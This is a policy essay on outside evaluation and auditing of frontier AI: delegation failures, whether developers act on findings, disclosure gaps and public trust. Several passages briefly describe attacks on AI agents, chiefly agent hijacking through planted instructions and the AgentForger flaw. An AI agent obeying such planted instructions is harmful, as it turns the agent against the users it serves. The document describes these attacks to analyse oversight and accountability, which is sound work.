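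In the Boeing case, the regulator's lack of information mattered as much as money. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX on its behalf. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

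All the proposals for AI would use outsiders instead of the developer's employees, which removes the most obvious fault. A clearinghouse would do little about the other fault, which is that an auditor may not learn of changes made after its approval. For example, an independent auditor that approved an early version of Ferrant-3 might not hear that Ferrant had later let the model send payments by itself. Brundage and colleagues call this problem configuration drift, and want continuous monitoring so that an audit's conclusions lapse when the system changes. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier has seven days to send the government a new report after concluding that a change has invalidated its earlier finding. This works only if the verifier sees the change, so it needs something like the embedded access in Amodei's plan.

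The FAA had also delegated so much that it struggled to judge the work it received. An agency that licenses AI verifiers could have the same problem, approving test methods that its own staff do not understand. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the Institute for Law and AI. The FRONTIER Act specifies no such sum, although it gives the Commerce Department the job of judging whether every part of a verifier's plan is adequate. Amodei's proposal to let government agencies run some tests themselves would help, because people who test models regularly are better able to notice when a private tester has done it badly.

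### Harms that approved auditors might never examine

A scheme that avoids the mistakes of Enron and Boeing could still check the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that assessors could overlook the most important causes of risk, ignore the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public.

The levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues do best on the first two. Their auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and would cover risks such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. The FRONTIER Act also covers internal use, but only for catastrophic risk. It defines that much as Illinois does, so its verifiers would likewise have no reason to examine Grok's sexualised images. However, the bill leaves states free to protect children from harmful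 AI and to regulate businesses that use AI.

The 2025 version of SB 813 does worst on the third danger because it would have given a certified company a defence against lawsuits from people its model had harmed. The FRONTIER Act gives developers no such defence, but its limit on state laws could leave the public with less protection if the federal scheme were weak or slow to start. Large developers would have a year before their first compliance audit, and the biggest would not need a licensed verifier until a year after the government had licensed one that could take new clients.

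The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have done little to change employers' behavior because its scope was too narrow.

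## Whether companies act on what outside testers find

New York City's hiring law shows that an audit can change very little. Most outside tests of frontier AI have even less force, because no law requires the developer to respond. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for public evidence that developers respond anyway.

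### From 449 reports to 179 serious findings

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They drew 1,120 distinct findings from these reports and classed 211 as adverse and trackable. Each of these was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

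Suppose a university lab reports that Ferrant-3, the invented model from earlier, scores 74 out of 100 for general ability, that chatbots in general refuse fewer harmful requests in long conversations, and that Ferrant-3 breaks into 19 of 50 practice networks when its safeguards are off. Only the last finding would be among the 211, because the score is not adverse and the finding about chatbots names no model.

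The study uses the companies' own frameworks to decide what counts as a hazard, so a developer cannot easily object that the researchers invented the standard. But these frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks, which narrows the study and would probably exclude much of the academic work on stereotypes or privacy.

Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each of these, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

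A public note saying that Ferrant had added a new filter because of the lab's report would count. It would not count if Ferrant only told the lab that it takes security seriously, or added the filter without telling anyone.

### What the researchers found

For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%, the researchers found no such response. They found one for the other 25.

Governments had not done much more. The Belfer Center study documents policymakers making some use of 40 of the 211 trackable findings (19%), and taking binding action in only one case. But governments had few binding powers in that period. The European Commission, for example, could not enforce the AI Act's duties for the most capable models until the last month the study covers.

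Another reason for the low uptake may be that evaluators do not write for officials. For *Audit Cards* (2025), researchers interviewed ten people who design, run or study AI evaluations. Some said policymakers lack time and technical knowledge and tend to read evaluation reports for the main points. The interviewees thought other evaluators used the reports more than policymakers did.

### A repair with a public record, and two without

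The clearest documented example of a repair is OpenAI's fix to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI, the American testing institute, got past the product's protections about half the time by combining ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

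OpenAI published this account itself and credited CAISI, so the repair has the features the Belfer researchers were looking for. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also announced the collaboration in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*. This case was easier than most because the flaws were partly conventional software bugs, which engineers know how to patch, and because OpenAI had agreed to work with the people who found them.

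OpenAI was nearly as quick with a flaw called AgentForger, which the security firm Zenity reported in June 2026. The flaw let an attacker set up an invisible agent with access to services the victim had already connected, then email it tasks and get the results by email. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI accepted the report within a day and fixed the flaw within three days. A study using the Belfer definition would still record this as no response if OpenAI did not publish a note crediting Zenity.

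SpaceXAI's response to the jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported is even less well documented, because the only reply was automatic. SpaceXAI may have blocked the jailbreak afterwards or done nothing. An outsider would have to try the jailbreak again to find out, and if it failed, they still would not know whether Barton-Cooper's email had prompted the change.

### How far silent repairs could lower the 86%

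The study therefore measures public, credited responses, and companies may have fixed more than they disclosed. A company may keep a fix quiet because a detailed note could help attackers find similar flaws, or because its lawyers worry that the note would be taken as an admission of negligence. A new version of the model may also remove a fault without anyone at the company connecting the change to a particular report.

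In this table, a silent repair is one that the company made but did not publicly document and credit. Nobody outside the companies knows how common silent repairs are, but we can easily calculate how much they would matter.

| Share of the 154 findings with a silent repair | Findings with no repair at all | Share of the 179 serious findings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 154 | 86% |
| One in ten (15) | 139 | 78% |
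| One in four (39) | 115 | 64% |
| Half (77) | 77 | 43% |
| Three in four (116) | 38 | 21% |

The share with no repair would fall below half only if companies had silently repaired at least 65 of the 154, or 42%. That would be a lot of unpublicised work, particularly since a company can improve its reputation by announcing a quick fix, as OpenAI did. But the number is not implausible, and nothing in the public record rules it out. The 86% is therefore good evidence that outsiders usually cannot trace what a company did about a serious finding, but much weaker evidence that the dangers remain.

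The researchers also had to judge which risks were significant and which responses were proportionate. In its 2025 exchange with Anthropic, for example, OpenAI answered several of Anthropic's findings by pointing to improvements in GPT-5. One reader might accept that as a specific change to the model, while another might object that OpenAI would have launched GPT-5 anyway.

Casper had already co-written papers calling for deeper access for auditors and fuller reporting, so a sceptic might suspect the researchers of judging companies strictly. Setting the criteria in advance protects against this to some extent. Mistakes about severity would also change the result less than repairs that companies made without announcing them. If 30 of the 154 unanswered findings were too minor to need a response, removing them would still leave 124 of 149 unanswered, or 83%.

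Timing may also have made companies look less responsive. A finding published in August 2026 was less than four months old when the study came out, and some faults take longer than that to fix properly.

The true picture could also be worse than the study suggests, because a documented repair may not work. If five of the 25 documented repairs had failed, the share of serious findings without a working repair would rise from 86% to 89%, not counting any undocumented repairs. For example, testers could still make fake nudes with Grok months after X had announced restrictions.

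Some findings also never reach the public. The study could not count faults that evaluators reported privately and developers fixed before release, which would be outside testing at its most useful. It also could not count faults that developers kept from being published, for example through the exit clauses that Charnock and colleagues warn about.

Companies can also influence how serious a finding looks. Google DeepMind pays outside experts to test its models, but its own staff rate how severe the results are and write the reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). If those staff underrate a problem, it may never appear in public as an adverse finding.

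Asking the companies could narrow the uncertainty. For *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of what the world's largest companies disclose about AI risks, researchers invited the 178 companies they had contact details for to correct the record. *Unmitigated?* also suggests interviewing companies and comparing their statements with incident reports and enforcement actions. Researchers could likewise send the 154 findings to developers and ask when and how they fixed any of the faults. Developers might exaggerate, but an evaluator can test a dated claim about a particular fault.

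### What happens after a finding in other industries

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. In those industries, a serious finding commonly starts a formal process in which the company must respond and correct the fault, and someone checks the correction. American rules provide an example from each industry.

| Industry | What the company has to do | How the authorities follow up |
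|---|---|---|
| Food | Recall dangerous food; the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a recall if the company refuses | FDA staff check that buyers received the warning and acted on it |
| Drugs | Answer an FDA warning letter, normally within 15 working days, and explain its corrections | The FDA assesses the corrections, often by inspecting the factory again, before it closes the case |
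| Energy (nuclear plants) | Explain why a violation happened, what it has done and when it will fully comply, usually within 30 days | Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors review the corrections |
| Transport (cars) | Tell owners about a safety defect, repair it free of charge and report progress every quarter | The road safety regulator can investigate whether the repair works |
| Finance (auditors of public companies) | Correct weaknesses in its quality controls within 12 months | The audit oversight board publishes its criticism if the firm fails to satisfy it |

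Suppose the university lab's finding about Ferrant-3 started a process like the one for nuclear plants. Within 30 days Ferrant would have to explain why its model can break into the networks, what it has changed and when it will finish the fix. An inspector would then repeat the test, ideally with a few variations, in case Ferrant had blocked only the lab's exact prompts. At present Ferrant can ignore the report, and the lab may not be able to repeat the test, because Ferrant can withdraw the lab's access.

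The comparison is slightly unfair to AI evaluators, most of whom are not regulators. METR cannot set Ferrant a deadline, however good its work is. The comparison is therefore a better argument for new laws than a criticism of evaluators. It also covers only how oversight works on paper, and the 737 MAX crashes showed that a formal process does not guarantee a good result.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, is a closer parallel for AI evaluators because it cannot order anyone to adopt its advice. When the Board makes a recommendation to the US Department of Transportation, the department must reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. A similar rule for AI would leave the decision with the developer but remove most of the uncertainty about whether it has fixed a problem without saying so.

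The audit oversight board's approach might suit findings that could help attackers. The board keeps its criticism of a firm's quality controls confidential for a year, and never publishes it if the firm fixes the problems within that time. This gives the firm a strong reason to act and keeps sensitive details private while it does. But the public never learns about the faults that were fixed, so researchers could not use the record to tell careful firms from careless ones.

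A legal duty to answer outside reports would probably be a modest burden if it covered only serious findings. The 179 in the Belfer study arose over 42 months, or about four a month across all the companies. Developers might still object that answering every report would take staff away from safety work. The duty would probably also attract more reports, including poor ones, so someone would have to screen them. A government institute or the independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose could do that.

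Such a rule is harder to write when testers have no agreed standard to cite. A nuclear inspector can name the regulation that a plant has broken, but AI evaluators often disagree about how to measure a model's dangerous abilities. NTIA's *Learning From Other Models* quotes a commenter who called financial reporting "a valuable skeleton" for holding AI companies to account. It also warns that reviews of companies' environmental and social records may not produce comparable or actionable results, because they use many factors and different standards. AI evaluation in 2026 looks more like those reviews than like financial reporting. But a duty to reply would work even without a common standard, because a developer that thinks a test is flawed could explain why.

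The EU's Code of Practice asks AI developers to account for outside evaluators' findings, and the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to respond to a licensed verifier. Neither covers a report from a university lab that tested a model without the developer's invitation.

### What evaluation reports leave out

A company can more easily dismiss a finding if the report does not explain how the tester reached it. For example, if the lab does not mention that it tested Ferrant-3 with the safeguards off, Ferrant can truthfully reply that its customers never see that version. Readers then cannot tell whether Ferrant needs better safeguards or only tighter control over who can switch them off.

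*Audit Cards* proposes a standard checklist for this kind of information. A completed card would state who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The auditors would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limits.

The researchers examined 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, to see how much of this evaluators already reported. They gave each report two points for each subject it covered fully, one for each it covered minimally and none for each it left out. The scores measure only how much a report disclosed, so a report could get full marks for review if it said that nobody had reviewed it and explained why.

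| Information about the evaluation | Reports that included it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Limits of the evaluation | 18 |
| Assumptions behind it | 12 |
| Testers' expertise | 12 |
| Testers' access, computing power or time | 7 |
| Testers' background | 3 |
| How testers were selected, conflicts of interest or contract terms | 3 |
| When the results would become out of date | 0 |

The reports therefore described the test better than the relationship between the tester and the company. The figure of three for selection and contracts is generous, because those reports mostly described terms for the people whose performance was compared with the model's, rather than terms for the evaluators.

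All three came from developers. Seven of the 20 reports came from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes. These scored slightly better overall than the developers' reports, but none got a point for explaining selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and only three got one for access and resources. Outside evaluators had the most to gain from disclosing this information, because readers value their reports mainly for their independence.

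The sample is small and fairly old. Practice has improved since then, at least among embedded evaluators such as METR and Transluce, which have disclosed many of their terms, but disclosure is still patchy across the industry. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The mapping includes only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss other ties.

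Companies can dismiss findings more easily because none of the reports state when their results expire. Developers update their models often, so a company can answer almost any finding by saying that it concerns an old version. Testers could prevent this by stating in advance which changes, such as substantial retraining, would make their results obsolete. A finding would then still stand if Ferrant merely renamed its model, but if Ferrant retrained it, someone would need to repeat the test before anyone could call the problem fixed.

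Filling in a card takes time, and small organisations with only a few days to test a model have little to spare. Several interviewees said companies' eagerness to launch already shortens testing. A card could also contain false statements, which *Audit Cards* accepts would be difficult to check. Still, an evaluator that had to state who paid it and how many days it had would find it harder to present a brief, lenient test as thorough.

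Few official documents called for this information in early 2025. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies the researchers examined, eight called for reports to cover matters such as how auditors were chosen and paid. Only two called for reports to state what access and resources auditors had: the EU's AI Act together with the draft Code of Practice, and an international scientific report on AI safety. None of the six company policies did, although developers know what access they have given.

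## Whether outside testing earns public trust

Few people will read an evaluation report, however fully it describes the tester's access and pay. At best, most will hear that independent experts tested a model, and that may make them trust the model more whether or not the testing was good.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, which is an attitude towards a person or institution, from trustworthiness, which depends on whether they are honest, competent and reliable. She argues that people do better if they trust what deserves it and distrust what doesn't, so more trust is a poor goal in itself.

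Suppose Ferrant, the invented developer from earlier, advertises Ferrant-3 with an "independently tested" badge. A small firm sees the badge and lets the model make payments from its bank account. If the outside testers only checked whether the model refuses to attack computer networks, the firm has learned nothing about how the model handles money. The badge doesn't make the model any safer, but the firm may skip checks it would otherwise have made. A law that required only the badge would mislead many firms in this way and could reduce the pressure on lawmakers to require anything better.

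A more specific badge would have helped. At a panel in July 2025, Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, said that "trust is not a property of machines" and that testers should examine narrow properties separately, according to Digital Watch's *Can we test for trust?* (2025). For example, a system that holds up under stress may still treat people unfairly.

Policymakers often want public trust because it gets people to use AI. Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action*, which announced a survey of 3,727 UK adults, describes trust as necessary for the British government's growth agenda. It also calls for AI to be safe and effective, so it doesn't treat trust as a substitute for safety. But a government in a hurry could settle for a safety badge, because it costs much less than making a model safer.

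*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) argues that auditing can add to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences. Frontier AI mostly does not meet the second condition, since outsiders could not trace any specific response to 86% of serious findings.

### Whom people want to test AI

Americans favour independent experts when they can choose between them, the government and the companies, according to a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on technology and national security (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll by AIPI, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, offered only the government and the companies, and respondents chose the government by a wide margin. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), by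 the polling firm Verasight, asked about independent review on its own. In the UK, *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a joint survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, asked who should be most responsible for safety.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Nationally representative sample of US adults, 2025 | Who should run safety tests before release? | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
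| AIPI | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | Should government review before release be required or voluntary? | Required 65%, voluntary 22%, not sure 14% |
| AIPI | The same voters | Who should set safety standards and check that companies meet them? | Government 62%, companies 24%, not sure 14% |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Should the most powerful systems need independent, third-party review before deployment? | Support 89%, oppose 11% |
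| Ada Lovelace Institute | 3,513 UK residents, October and November 2024 | Who should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely? | Independent regulator 58%, companies developing AI 58% |

The answers to the first and last questions add up to more than 100% because people could name more than one body. Many Americans who want independent experts to test AI therefore also want the government or the company to test it.

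Support for outside review is broad, but it may not be well informed. Verasight also asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge a particular model's safety. Of those polled, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

People also care less about who oversees AI when they have to weigh it against other things. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Putting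 governments in charge instead of firms made a difference of only about three points. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The experiment did not include the option of private auditors supervised by government, which several American proposals would create.

Low trust in government may explain why Americans put independent experts first. In May 2026, Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) put Americans' net trust in AI companies to use AI responsibly at -14, and the federal government scored even lower. Trust in government also shifts with politics. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. Government approval might therefore reassure different people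 after each election. This is less of a problem in Southeast Asia, where people trust their own governments to regulate AI more than North Americans and Europeans do, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

### Whether laws would make people more comfortable

The British survey asked people what would make them more comfortable with the use of AI, and let them pick several answers. Laws and regulation came first, at 72%, up from 62% in the 2022–23 survey. Respondents also picked a way to appeal against an AI system's decision (65%) and information about how the system had reached it (61%). The Ada Lovelace Institute drew its sample from a panel recruited at random, and 62% of those it invited took part, so the result is more reliable than most online polls.

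Most of the British public wants a powerful AI regulator. A later Ada Lovelace Institute poll found that 89% supported an independent AI regulator that could enforce its rules, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. In Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, 78% wanted the AI Security Institute or a similar body to have real powers to make AI systems safe.

These surveys covered laws and regulators in general, and a law on AI need not require any testing. An American survey, Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, came closer to measuring whether testing earns trust. In it, 55% of 1,000 adults said they would trust AI models more if companies paused or slowed development so that each release could be evaluated more carefully. Among people who use AI every day, 72% said so. But the question combined testing with a slowdown, so some of those people may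 have wanted only the slowdown.

All of these answers are also predictions, and people often misjudge how a future law would make them feel, especially when they haven't seen its details.

### Experiments with labels

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on how people react to certification labels. The 302 participants read descriptions of six AI systems, three with low stakes, such as recommending music, and three with high stakes, such as diagnosing illness or screening job applicants. Each participant rated systems with and without a label. The label significantly increased both their trust in the systems and their willingness to use them, and the effect was greater when the stakes were high.

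A statistically significant change is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small. The same people judged both versions, so some may also have guessed that the researchers expected them to prefer the label.

What the label certified matters more for the public. Scharowski and colleagues used a real label, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, which auditors award after checking 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The reliability criteria include keeping a service running, which is very different from getting a diagnosis right. Some participants may therefore have trusted a medical system more because of a label that certified little about its medical ability, much as the small firm trusted Ferrant's badge.

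*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports another experiment, in which seals generally did not change participants' trust in an AI system. Trust did increase among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. If the finding holds for frontier AI, an evaluator's approval would do little to reassure people who have never heard of the evaluator. Murphy (2018) notes in *The Seal of Approval* that more than 50 years of research on third-party seals for other products has also produced mixed results on whether they work.

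Neither experiment establishes whether people can tell a strong audit from a weak one. People do seem to care about the difference. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), they liked the idea of an unbiased third party issuing AI labels and had mixed feelings about companies certifying themselves. But they may not be able to recognize the difference. Participants in the study by Wischnewski and colleagues wanted verification of AI systems more than anything else, yet they understood verification seals less than any other kind.

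A simple experiment could help show whether outside testing earns public trust. Researchers could describe Ferrant-3 to three random groups, telling the first nothing about testing, the second that outsiders had spent three days with the public product, and the third that outsiders had spent three months with the company's staff and records. If trust rose equally in the second and third groups, Ferrant would have no reputational reason to pay for the longer audit.

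### No evidence yet from real testing

No study seems to have examined whether any real testing scheme for frontier AI has changed public trust. Surveys of general attitudes give little sign that one has. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) surveyed 3,152 US adults in June 2026 and found that trust in AI was low and largely unchanged from the year before, although more people were using it. A separate Gallup survey, *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), found that 27% trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

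Outside testing expanded over the same period, but these figures don't show that it failed to earn trust. Many people had probably never heard of it, and most of the embedded assessments began after June. Other worries were also growing. For example, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79%. Trust might have fallen further without the testing, or the testing might have made no difference.

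The first compulsory audits in Illinois will offer a better opportunity to study public trust. Researchers could survey people before and after the first reports come out, and ask whether they had heard of the reports. They could also check whether people lost trust in a company that did badly. Such a loss would be a good sign that the audits were informing the public rather than merely reassuring it.

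### Whether outside testing gives false comfort

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, warns against relying on evaluators' private judgement while there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. If an evaluator visits a company and publishes only a verdict, outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluator investigated properly. A company could then choose a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing.

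Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could reach their own conclusions on the difficult questions. Companies could also copy each other's safety methods, and people who don't profit from faster development could help set standards. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time make full openness impossible. METR, for instance, explained its methods in its report on the Hugging Face incident but did not include the prompts or code.

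The best defence of evaluators' private judgements is that the public would often be worse off without them. Some evidence would help attackers or competitors if published, so without an outside evaluator only the company could interpret it. METR's report on Anthropic, though heavily redacted, included information that Anthropic's own public report did not. Brundage and colleagues add that outside assessors who manage conflicts of interest have better incentives than companies, because their whole reputation depends on being accurate.

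However, that last point depends partly on Cotra's remedy, because an evaluator's reputation suffers only if someone can discover its mistakes. Where evidence must stay secret, a second evaluator could read the same files and publish its own conclusion. People outside still could not check the evidence, but they would no longer depend on one organisation's judgement.

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI argue that outside evaluations do more harm than good. They say evaluators accept that a company may keep building more powerful models until someone proves that a particular one is dangerous. The campaigners want companies to prove, before continuing, that their work will not cause a catastrophe. They also argue that evaluations draw money and talent away from the campaign for binding laws, and that people take evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that there is no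 emergency.

But the burden of proof falls on the public because companies can generally release a product unless a law stops them, not because evaluators put it there. Ending outside tests would not change that, and it would remove much of the evidence for a stricter law. A law that required companies to prove safety would also need reliable tests and people to check the results. The claim about money and talent is harder to judge, because donors who support evaluators might not otherwise fund a campaign for a ban.

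The campaigners' objection is strongest when a test is inconclusive. Suppose evaluators have three weeks with Ferrant-3 and cannot determine whether it would help someone make a dangerous virus. Ferrant can launch the model if the rule allows release unless evaluators find a danger, but must wait if the rule requires the company to show that the model is safe. Evaluators could run the same tests under either rule, so lawmakers can move the burden of proof to companies without giving up outside testing.

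Many Americans seem to want companies to do more to show that their AI is safe. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. That figure probably overstates support, because respondents saw no argument against the statement. But when asked to choose between a formal safety review before release and relying mostly on companies' own tests, 68% still chose the review and 20% chose the companies' tests.
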